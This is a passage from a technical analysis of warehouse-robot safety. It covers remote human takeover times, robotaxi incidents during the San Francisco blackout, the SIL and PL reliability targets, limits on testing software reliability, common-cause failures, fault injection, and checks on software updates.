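| Remote driving: steer the robot over a network | A fraction of a second for each correction | Live video with little delay; the robot's speed and position | The driver for the movements; the company for the connection |
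| Remote advice: answer a question while the robot keeps control | As long as the robot can safely wait | The scene in question, and the age of the pictures | The adviser for the answer; the supplier for how the robot uses it |
| Recovery: check, free or restart a stopped robot | Minutes to hours | Why the robot stopped; what is around and under it | The site operator for sending someone; the supplier for a stop that stays safe until then |

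Some companies that run driverless vehicles say they don't rely on a person taking over immediately. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's letter to Markey says the company doesn't design its requests for help to prevent imminent collisions.

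### How far the robot travels while a person reacts

If a remote person needs five seconds to understand an alarm and press "stop", the warehouse robot, moving at 1.5 metres per second, travels 7.5 metres in that time and another 1.2 metres while braking, or 8.7 metres in all. If someone is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 15.5 metres before the remote person presses "stop" and keeps shrinking while the robot brakes, so the alarm would have to come when the two are about 19 metres apart. No sensor on the robot can give that much warning of a guard who steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead.

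The robot therefore needs a fallback that keeps it safe during those five seconds. The fallback has to prevent the collision without the person, who will take over too late to do so. A person can count towards safety only where the robot can wait safely.

Sometimes the robot can wait safely only for a limited time. Let *H* be how long it can hold its position without harm, and *R* the time until the person has finished helping. The safety argument then assumes that *R* is less than *H*, and P(not *A*) must include the chance that it isn't, along with the chance that other assumptions fail. A robot in a clear aisle might have an *H* of eight hours. In front of a fire door, *H* is 60 seconds, and the person must both notice the alarm and finish helping in that time.

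### How long people take to regain control

Most of the evidence on *R* comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies in which drivers took control back from a car. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages under different conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone, and less time when the situation was urgent.

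An average response time doesn't show the slowest responses, which matter most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour and take back control when asked, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In 25.7 seconds, the warehouse robot would travel nearly 39 metres.

Drivers also need time to regain steady control after taking hold of the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to steer steadily again.

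A fatal aviation accident shows how long it can take to regain awareness. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the French accident investigators, the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The pilots were trained, awake and in the cockpit, but the instruments and warnings were confusing.

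### Why watching a reliable machine is difficult

Attention fades quickly when people monitor something continuously. This weakens a plan that a supplier might propose, in which someone watches the robots continuously so that they already know the situation when an alarm comes. In a 1948 experiment, Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its rare double steps. They missed about 16 percent in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second.

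People are more likely to miss a machine's failures when it usually works reliably. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people carry out simulated flight tasks while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Participants noticed 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. The difficulty arose when participants had other tasks to do as well, as guards and remote operators usually do.

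These results transfer only partly to robots. A slow robot on wheels can usually stop and wait, which a car on a motorway can't do safely, so its operator may have far more time to respond. But the figures probably understate how long a remote operator needs. A driver in a simulator sits behind the wheel with a view of the road, and knows that something will happen during the session. A remote operator on call has to open the right camera, work out where the robot is and recall what it was doing, perhaps after weeks without a serious alarm. The manager should treat a few seconds as a best case and measure response times on the night shift.

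### One person and a hundred robots

Having more robots share one remote person lowers the cost per robot, but it also increases the number of alarms that person receives. Suppose a company runs 100 warehouse robots that each do 20 tasks an hour. If almost all the tasks succeed and 5 percent of the successful ones trigger a false alarm, the robots send about 100 false alarms an hour, or one every 36 seconds. At one real failure per 1,000 tasks, the person would also receive about two real alarms an hour.

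If each alarm takes 30 seconds to deal with, the false alarms alone take up 50 minutes of every hour. One person could in theory just manage that, but alarms arrive irregularly, so some have to wait. A standard queueing model, with random arrivals and varying handling times that average 30 seconds, gives an average wait of two and a half minutes. Adding a second person cuts the wait to about six seconds. If each alarm takes two minutes instead, the work fills 200 minutes of every hour, and even four people would be busy 83 percent of the time.

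Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, although not every car is on the road at once. Waymo also told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers. A site manager therefore can't use this ratio to staff robots that stop and wait for an answer every time they ask for help.

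### When every robot asks at once

The queueing calculation also assumes that the robots' requests are unrelated. A power cut breaks this assumption because the lights go out in every aisle and each robot's camera monitor reports unfamiliar images. The wireless network may fail too. If all 100 robots request help at once, two people working at 30 seconds per request need 25 minutes to clear the queue. Handling every request within a minute would take 50 people. A faulty software update or a closed fire shutter could have the same effect.

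On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a remote person's confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account of the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

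Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Traffic lights began failing around noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. The cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

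Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops instead of cars. The authority's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits the remaining 4 percent of stops.

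SFCTA reports that at least three cars also obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency director told a March 2026 hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge had therefore overwhelmed both the people advising the cars and the people answering the city's calls.

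Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the staffing and the late suspension, but the cars were also designed on the assumption that a prompt answer would usually come, and they were allowed to wait in intersections until it did. The wait was unsafe because a car in an intersection has not reached a minimal risk condition.

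Waymo says it has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. Reducing requests is a better remedy than hiring for the peak, but marking blackouts helps only during power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. ABC7 San Francisco also reported that the city's mayor then asked the state for rules covering major events and emergencies. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

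Stopped robots can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis in the power cut blocked others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each adviser handles one car's question in isolation. In a warehouse with narrow aisles, somebody needs to see all the robots and have the authority to decide which moves first.

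### Delay and lost connections

Network delay matters most in remote driving, because the driver steers using video that is already out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The companies that answered reported typical one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, long enough for the warehouse robot to travel 0.75 metres.

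The report treats these delays as a serious risk for remote advice too, although it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous level. For a robot that stands still while it asks, a few hundred milliseconds of delay matter little compared with the total age of the answer. If an adviser looks at a picture of a clear aisle and replies 40 seconds later, a guard could have walked 64 metres by then. The robot should discard answers older than a set limit and check its own sensors again before it moves.

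A person cannot take over remotely if the connection is lost. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, so the same event can leave robots needing help and block their requests for it. The table shows what four companies told Markey about remote control and lost contact.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle? | If contact fails |
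|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | The truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| Nuro | No | The vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | The vehicle checks the connection before it accepts any command |
| Waymo | Only by prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training as of February 2026 | The car drives on until it finds a place to pull over |

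Even the two companies that allow some remote movement begin it at or near a standstill, so the person helps with recovery and doesn't have to prevent a crash. The warehouse robot can follow the same rule. If it loses contact, it should go to its planned final state by itself and stay there.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

Each of the seven companies assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of that protection. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car correctly stopped on 12 January for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a remote adviser a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The adviser answered "No", and the car drove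 past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's report raises the possibility that the adviser lacked a US driving licence or was looking at delayed pictures. The adviser worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing is an unlikely explanation, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The design problem would remain whatever the cause. A robot can reject advice that conflicts with what it can detect, such as a path through a cyclist, but because it asks for help mainly when it is unsure, it may have no reliable way to check the answer. In this case the car was right to be cautious, and a single mistaken reply overrode it.

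A supplier can reduce the harm from wrong answers. If two people must independently confirm that nobody is lying under the warehouse robot, one person's mistake isn't enough to set it moving, though both may miss someone the cameras don't show.

### What companies disclose about remote staff

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo disclosed that about half its advisers work in the Philippines, but it treats the ratio of staff to cars as confidential and declined to give it to San Francisco's supervisors in March. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo had also at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. It published the number of stops three weeks later.

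Companies have been more open about working conditions. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work, and Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts. Twelve hours is a long time to stay alert, even with breaks and Aurora's procedures for reporting fatigue.

Delivery robots and home robots also raise the question of what a person can be asked to take over. Starship's count of unsupervised road crossings doesn't show how many people are on call or how often they help. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid Neo in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could, with the owner's permission, remotely operate the robot for chores it had not yet learned. This is remote driving among people, so the robot's own speed and force limits have to stay active while a person is in control.

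The manager should ask the supplier for the number of requests per robot per hour, the slowest and average response times, and the number of robots each person serves at night. A supplier that treats these figures as secret can share them under a confidentiality agreement. Without the figures, nobody can calculate whether *R* will be less than *H*.

### Last resort or someone to blame

There is a good case for keeping people available. No sensor on the warehouse robot can reliably establish that nobody is trapped beneath it, but a person looking through a camera or kneeling beside it often can. After a Waymo car hit a child at low speed in Santa Monica, California, it braked and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote adviser called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian had moved off without a person checking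 first. People can also deal with situations that no designer foresaw, and an unattended robot will eventually encounter one.

Critics reply that a company can use the person to absorb blame for a poor design. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame for a failure as the front of a car takes the force of a crash, despite having little control over the system. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's design left emergency braking largely to the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to address complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to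 endangerment in 2023.

Both views can be right about the same robot, depending on which job the person has. If an average person, alert and properly trained, would probably have failed too, the fault lies in the design or the staffing. Even a conscientious adviser can't promptly answer several hundred cars in a queue. Waymo told Markey that it immediately withdraws an adviser's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may keep the same adviser from repeating the mistake, but it doesn't change the wording of the question or the pressure of the queue. Aurora says it investigates such errors to see whether its tools or procedures need to change, which is more likely to help the next person.

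### When a handover may count in the safety argument

The supplier may credit a person with reducing risk only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The robot reaches a state it can hold safely before it depends on an answer.
2. It can hold that state for longer than the slowest response the argument allows, including when every robot asks at once.
3. The person can see what they need to answer the question, and has the authority and the means to act.
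4. A missing or outdated answer leaves the robot where it is.
5. One wrong answer cannot by itself cause serious harm.
6. Unannounced drills on the real shift, including some with the network or power off, have confirmed the response times.

For the warehouse robot, this gives very different results in different situations.

| Situation | Longest safe wait | Credit for a person |
|---|---|---|
| A guard steps into the robot's path | None | None; the speed limit and the protective stop must be enough |
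| The scanner fails in a clear aisle | Until morning | Yes, for checking the scanner before a restart |
| The robot may have touched someone, who may need help | Minutes at most | Only if someone can see the robot and reach it within that time |
| The motors fail in front of a fire door | 60 seconds | Only if someone trained to move the robot is always within reach |
| A power cut stops all the robots in their bays | Until the staff arrive | Yes, if every robot stays safe without power or a connection |

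The third row is the hardest, because the robot may be pinning an injured guard. A remote adviser can call an ambulance but can't lift the robot. If the manager can't keep a second trained person in the building at night, either the robot shouldn't work where it could pin someone, or the cleaners and guards have to stay out of its aisles until the morning shift arrives.

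## Showing that the monitor is reliable enough

If nobody can free a pinned guard in time, the robot must not hit the guard. The earlier calculations give the distance at which it has to brake, but not how often the scanner, the monitor or the brakes will fail while a person is in the way. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, expresses the likelihood of such failures as a failure rate, which suppliers quote as a safety integrity level (SIL) or a performance level (PL).

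### Measuring a safety function

A safety function is the complete chain from detecting a danger to making the machine safe. For the robot's protective stop, the chain consists of the scanner, the monitor, the relay that cuts the motors' power, and the brakes. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Machine Safety* that a performance level applies to the whole chain, not just the scanner.

Engineers measure the reliability of such a chain in one of two ways. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safety function doesn't work when it is needed. This measure suits functions that rarely have to act, which the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs defines as no more than once a year. For functions that act more often, engineers use the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, so a scanner fault that stops the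 robot at once doesn't count. Cleaners and guards may trigger the protective stop many times a night, so the hourly figure applies.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), and ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, uses performance levels (PLs) from a to e. The table matches the two scales by their hourly failure rates and adds the figures for failure on demand from Lundteigen's slides *Design og analyse funksjonell sikkerhet*. A rate of 10⁻⁶ means one failure per million hours.

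| SIL | PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None given |
| 1 | b and c | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | None | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

SIL 2 and PL d allow at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the monitor's computer 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ times, and the relay and brakes together 3 × 10⁻⁷ times. Any of these failures disables the stop, so the rates add up to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within this limit. If the stop also depends on a camera network that misses a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, the total rises to about 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is too high even for PL a, however reliable the hardware is.

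How often the function acts also matters, because switches wear out. Lundteigen's example is a circular saw with a door switch and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay). If the door opens once a day, the contactor's mean time to a dangerous failure is about 55,000 years, which expresses a very low failure rate rather than a lifespan. If the door opens once a minute for 16 hours a day, the figure falls to 57 years. A monitor with many false alarms can therefore wear out the parts it depends on.

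### Worn parts, design faults and classifiers

These calculations cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that welds shut. Engineers know roughly how often such parts fail, and a second relay helps because the two are unlikely to fail on the same night. IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, contrasts these failures with systematic faults, such as an undersized part or a software bug, which are in the system from its design onwards. Running a second copy of the same software doesn't help, because it contains the same bug. IEC (2022) covers both kinds under safety integrity, but the standards deal with systematic faults mainly by prescribing how to develop and check the system, with stricter practices at higher levels.

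A neural network that classifies camera images fits neither category neatly. It doesn't wear out, and like software with a bug, it makes the same error whenever it receives the same image. But it has no faulty line of code to correct, and its developers know from the start that it will make errors. Its error rate also depends on what the robot encounters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

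Engineers can't simply add a safety margin to software. A brake designed for twice the expected load will probably cope with the expected load, but software has no comparable measure of stress because it fails on particular combinations of events.

Accuracy is also measured per image, while a SIL needs a rate per hour. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how to convert one into the other. If a program fails on each input with probability *p* and processes *n* inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is

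1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *np*, when *np* is small.

At ten images a second, a classifier processes *n* = 36,000 images an hour. To keep the error rate below 10⁻⁶ an hour, the probability of error per image, *p*, would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy makes about 360 errors an hour at that rate of processing.

This comparison overstates the danger when nobody is nearby and understates it when the network misses the same person in consecutive images. To turn accuracy into a failure rate, a supplier has to know which errors are dangerous, how long they last and how often people cross the robot's path.

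### What failure-free hours can show

A supplier might avoid these questions by running the robot for a long time and counting dangerous failures. Suppose such failures occur at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* hours is

e^(−*λN*).

When the rate of dangerous failures, *λ*, equals 3/*N* per hour, the chance of *N* hours without one is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. At any higher rate, the chance is even lower. Engineers therefore use 3/*N* as the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after *N* hours without a dangerous failure.

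To show a dangerous failure rate below one in a million hours, the supplier needs about 3 million failure-free hours. One robot working ten hours a night would take roughly 820 years to accumulate them, and a hundred robots would take more than eight years. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Agility Robotics' humanoids had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal. Even if none of those hours had a dangerous failure, they would be about 46 times too few. The upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is in the band for PL a.

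The barriers around the earlier Digit models weaken this evidence further. An hour of operation counts as evidence about a safety function only if a dangerous failure in that hour would have been noticed. Behind a barrier, a robot that had completely lost the ability to detect people could keep working for months without anyone noticing. The new Digit 5 also has different legs, sensors and software from those models.

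Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees *N* hours without a failure should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at *N*/(*N* + *t*). The chance of completing the next million hours without a failure would then be about 6 percent after 65,000 failure-free hours and 75 percent after 3 million.

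### The limits of testing

Both 1990s papers deal mainly with much stricter targets than SIL 2. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft computer that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing a single copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then ask whether finding and fixing bugs shortens the process. In an earlier experiment, programmers had recorded how a program's failure rate fell as they removed each of its first bugs. Butler and Finelli extend that trend to the aircraft target and calculate that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Later bugs take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems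 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The same trend gives a milder result for the warehouse robot. At ten decisions a second and a target of one failure in a million hours, developers would have to remove 17 bugs, and the last would appear after about 70 years of running time. A hundred robots running around the clock would find it in under nine months. Butler and Finelli class such a target as "moderate reliability", so their argument doesn't rule out showing SIL 2 from operating experience. A fleet the size of Amazon's, more than a million robots, could log 3 million hours in an afternoon if all the robots ran the same software. But a fleet gains this experience only after release, when people are already exposed to the risk.

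### Prior evidence, simulation and other replies

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. The supplier may have built similar products before, followed a strict development process or proved parts of the software correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts and examine how much. If a company's first eight products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 percent. This assumes that the projects are alike and that someone checked whether the earlier products succeeded. They also calculate that, to expect about a million failure-free hours after a test of only a thousand, an observer must essentially have expected a million before the test.

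Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that good development practice is evidence that software has no faults, but not that it has a particular failure rate above zero. This evidence helps with a monitor that compares a distance with a threshold, because a few lines of code may well be free of faults, but not with a classifier that is known to make errors. Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still don't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system.

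The other main reply is simulation, which can test many situations faster than they occur. Suppose a person crosses the robot's path once an hour on average, and the robot may fail dangerously in at most one crossing in a million. The supplier then needs 3 million simulated crossings without a failure. At one second each, a single computer finishes in 35 days. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but warn that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the software that checks each result.

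Importance sampling makes rare failures easier to study by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose one crossing in 10,000 involves both a wet floor and someone running. If the robot fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated crossings of this kind, such crossings contribute

1/10,000 × 100/10,000 = 10⁻⁶

failures per crossing. Ordinary sampling would have needed about a million simulated crossings to produce one such failure. The first factor still has to come from real observations, though, and a dangerous condition that nobody included contributes nothing to the estimate.

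Another approach is to require less reliability from the monitor. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the same difficulty, that testing can't bound the failure rate of avionics software tightly enough. The warehouse manager can lower the robot's speed or keep people out of the aisles, so that fewer monitor failures lead to injury. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest that society may accept a weaker requirement early in a system's life, provided that it treats this as a decision about acceptable risk and doesn't overstate the technical evidence.

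Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software because they believe these probabilities are impossible to establish and encourage self-deception. They have a point, since Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses of very improbable accidents are often wrong. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one development practice to another must believe that the preferred practice leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequency.

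### Does 99 percent recognition satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that PRISM, their monitor for predicting whether a humanoid can stop safely, can meet SIL 2 because it can recognise more than 99 percent of unsafe states. At its strictest setting in simulation, the monitor missed 0.62 percent of unsafe states, which is numerically within the 1 percent limit on probability of failure on demand that one column of the table above gives for SIL 2.

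That column is for protection that acts at most once a year. In the task Sun and colleagues tested, the humanoid was in an unsafe state more than a quarter of the time, mostly while picking up or putting down an object. If the monitor had to recognise an unsafe state only once an hour, a miss rate of 0.62 percent would mean 0.0062 dangerous failures an hour, about 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit.

The paper's other results fall short even in the column favorable to the claim. They come from different monitors and thresholds, so the table shows how much the figure varies across them but not how any one monitor deteriorates.

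| Test | Unsafe states missed | Safe states recognised | Matching band for failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strictest setting | 0.6% | 62.1% | SIL 2 |
| States recorded on the real robot | 5.9% | 70.0% | SIL 1 |
| Simulation with higher floor friction | 25.3% | 91.5% | None |

The sample is also small. The real-robot figure comes from five runs, each with one pick and one placement, or about ten separate dangerous episodes. Even if the monitor had recognised the danger in all ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 percent. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 independent episodes without a miss.

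A SIL also covers the whole safety function, including the cameras that locate the robot, the computer, the fallback controller and the switch, which the researchers haven't connected yet. Recognition rates don't show how the developers controlled design faults or whether the hardware tolerates a failure.

### When the monitor and the controller fail together

Suppliers may also try to reach a low failure rate by multiplying two moderate ones. Suppose the robot's controller fails to slow down for a person in 1 percent of crossings, and the monitor fails to stop the robot in 1 percent. If the failures are independent, both fail in one crossing in 10,000. Otherwise, the controller's failure rate must be multiplied by the monitor's failure rate in the crossings where the controller has failed. If the monitor always fails in those crossings, both fail in one crossing in 100.

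Shared parts push the result towards that worse figure. If the controller and the monitor use one scanner, dust on its window affects both. A drop in battery voltage can restart both computers. If both programs use the same software library to convert scans into positions, one bug can make both misplace a person. If a tenth of each one's failures come from such shared causes, both fail together in about 11 crossings in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent failures.

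A controller and monitor on separate equipment can still fail together if both learned from the same data. Suppose the supplier trained the controller and a camera-based monitor on recordings from the day shift. In the 4 percent of crossings that take place in dim light, each fails 20 percent of the time. In the rest, each fails about 0.2 percent of the time, for an overall failure rate of 1 percent. Even if they fail independently under each kind of lighting, both fail in about 16 crossings in 10,000, almost all of them in dim light. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

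In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs each. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Other researchers found the same, although some disputed how widely the results of such experiments apply.

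A long test may not reveal that the versions' failures are dependent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would conclude that the system is more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

ISO 13849 addresses common-cause failures through a checklist of countermeasures. According to IFA, most designs with self-tests or two channels must score at least 65 of 100 points. It lists contamination, overheating and short circuits as typical shared causes. The score is evidence that the designers took precautions, but it isn't a probability. A checklist for control hardware also won't reveal that two networks learned from the same recordings.

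The supplier can reduce the dependence by giving the monitor its own scanner, power supply and computer, and by basing it on distances instead of learned images. Keeping the monitor small also helps. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only when few components interact and their failures affect each other in simple ways.

### Breaking the monitor on purpose

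In fault injection, the supplier deliberately causes faults to check whether the safeguards handle them. The supplier can unplug the scanner, crash the monitor, freeze the scan, delay messages by 0.2 seconds, corrupt part of the computer's memory or hold the relay closed. For each fault, the supplier records whether a self-test detected it and whether the robot stopped in time.

The results help estimate diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect. ISO 13849 calls coverage between 60 and 90 percent low, and between 90 and 99 percent medium. If the self-tests catch 92 of 100 injected faults, the supplier may want to claim medium coverage. But Lundteigen's formula weights each part by its rate of dangerous failure, so the claim would be wrong if the eight missed faults included the most common one. Fault injection also tests only the faults that someone thought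 of.

A proof test looks for failures that the self-tests miss. Suppose the parts of the protective stop together develop hidden failures at a rate of *λ* per hour, and staff test the complete stop every *T* hours. A failure can occur at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The probability that the stop is out of action at a given moment is therefore about

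*λT*/2.

With *λ* = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the average probability of failure on demand is 0.2 percent with a yearly test and 0.0006 percent with a daily test. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists proof tests and diagnostics among the measures that count towards this probability. The braking test at the start of each shift can serve as a proof test if it begins with an object in front of the scanner and ends with the wheels stopped. Otherwise, a hidden failure may go unnoticed until the robot doesn't stop for a person. However, repeating a test with the same upright dummy every night won't reveal that the camera network misses people lying down.

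The monitor also needs protection against its own delays. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a safe response if a program doesn't report in time. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (de Niza, Andersson and Moreno) describes a version that has a small part of each control cycle reserved for it. If the main program hasn't finished when its time runs out, the operating system pauses it and runs a short, verified piece of code that issues a safe command.

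They tested this on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. The monitor checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver, and the researchers could not guarantee how long each check would take. When the monitor took too long, the watchdog made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. The program's late answer relies on old sensor readings, so the designers also have to decide whether to discard it.

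A watchdog on the same computer as the monitor stops working if the operating system freezes. For the warehouse robot, a separate timer circuit can apply the brakes when the monitor's heartbeat signal stops. The timer can't detect a monitor that keeps sending the heartbeat but wrongly reports a clear aisle, so the supplier also has to feed the monitor known dangerous readings at intervals and check its output.

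### Evidence after release

Once the robots are in use, engineers can begin to replace their assumptions about the monitor's reliability with data from the robots' logs. *Pålitelighetsanalyse av sikkerhetsfunksjoner*, a course at the Norwegian university NTNU, advises engineers to collect and classify failures, recalculate reliability periodically and adjust how often they test.

Interventions provide the most evidence. If people trigger 40 protective stops a night, the robots complete 1,000 in 25 nights. If none of those stops leaves a smaller gap than the calculation allows, the chance of a late stop is probably below 0.3 percent. A stop that leaves too small a gap is a near miss, and the supplier should investigate it as if the robot had hit someone.

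If the scanner misses a person, the monitor doesn't stop the robot and the log shows nothing, which is a serious gap in this record. A fall in the number of interventions may therefore mean that fewer people are walking the aisles, or that the monitor is detecting fewer of them. To check for missed detections, the supplier can compare the log with footage from ceiling cameras over a few aisles, or have staff push a dummy into the robot's path at unannounced times.

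A rise from 4 interventions a month to 8 could easily be chance because the counts are so small. A rise from 100 to 150 probably isn't, so the supplier should check whether more people are around, the sensors have drifted or the controller has changed.

A dangerous failure during service calls for a fix, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. The supplier can be confident that the software is at least as reliable as before the failure only if it is confident that the fix added no fault. A cautious supplier therefore restarts the count of failure-free hours after each fix.

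### What a software update invalidates

Routine updates raise the same problem, even when no failure prompts them. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that received new versions of its skills over six rounds, and repeated the simulation with 15 random seeds. Some of the new versions were deliberately harmful, for example by requesting wider permissions or interfering with recovery. When the software activated every version without checks, 72.9 percent of tasks succeeded, but the share of unsafe activations reached 60 percent by the last round.

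With checks, success was slightly lower at 67.4 percent, and no unsafe version became active. The checks tested whether each new version fitted the existing software, obeyed the same rules, behaved acceptably and left the fallback and monitoring intact. Even if all 90 rounds counted as independent tests, the true rate of unsafe activations could still be about 3 percent.

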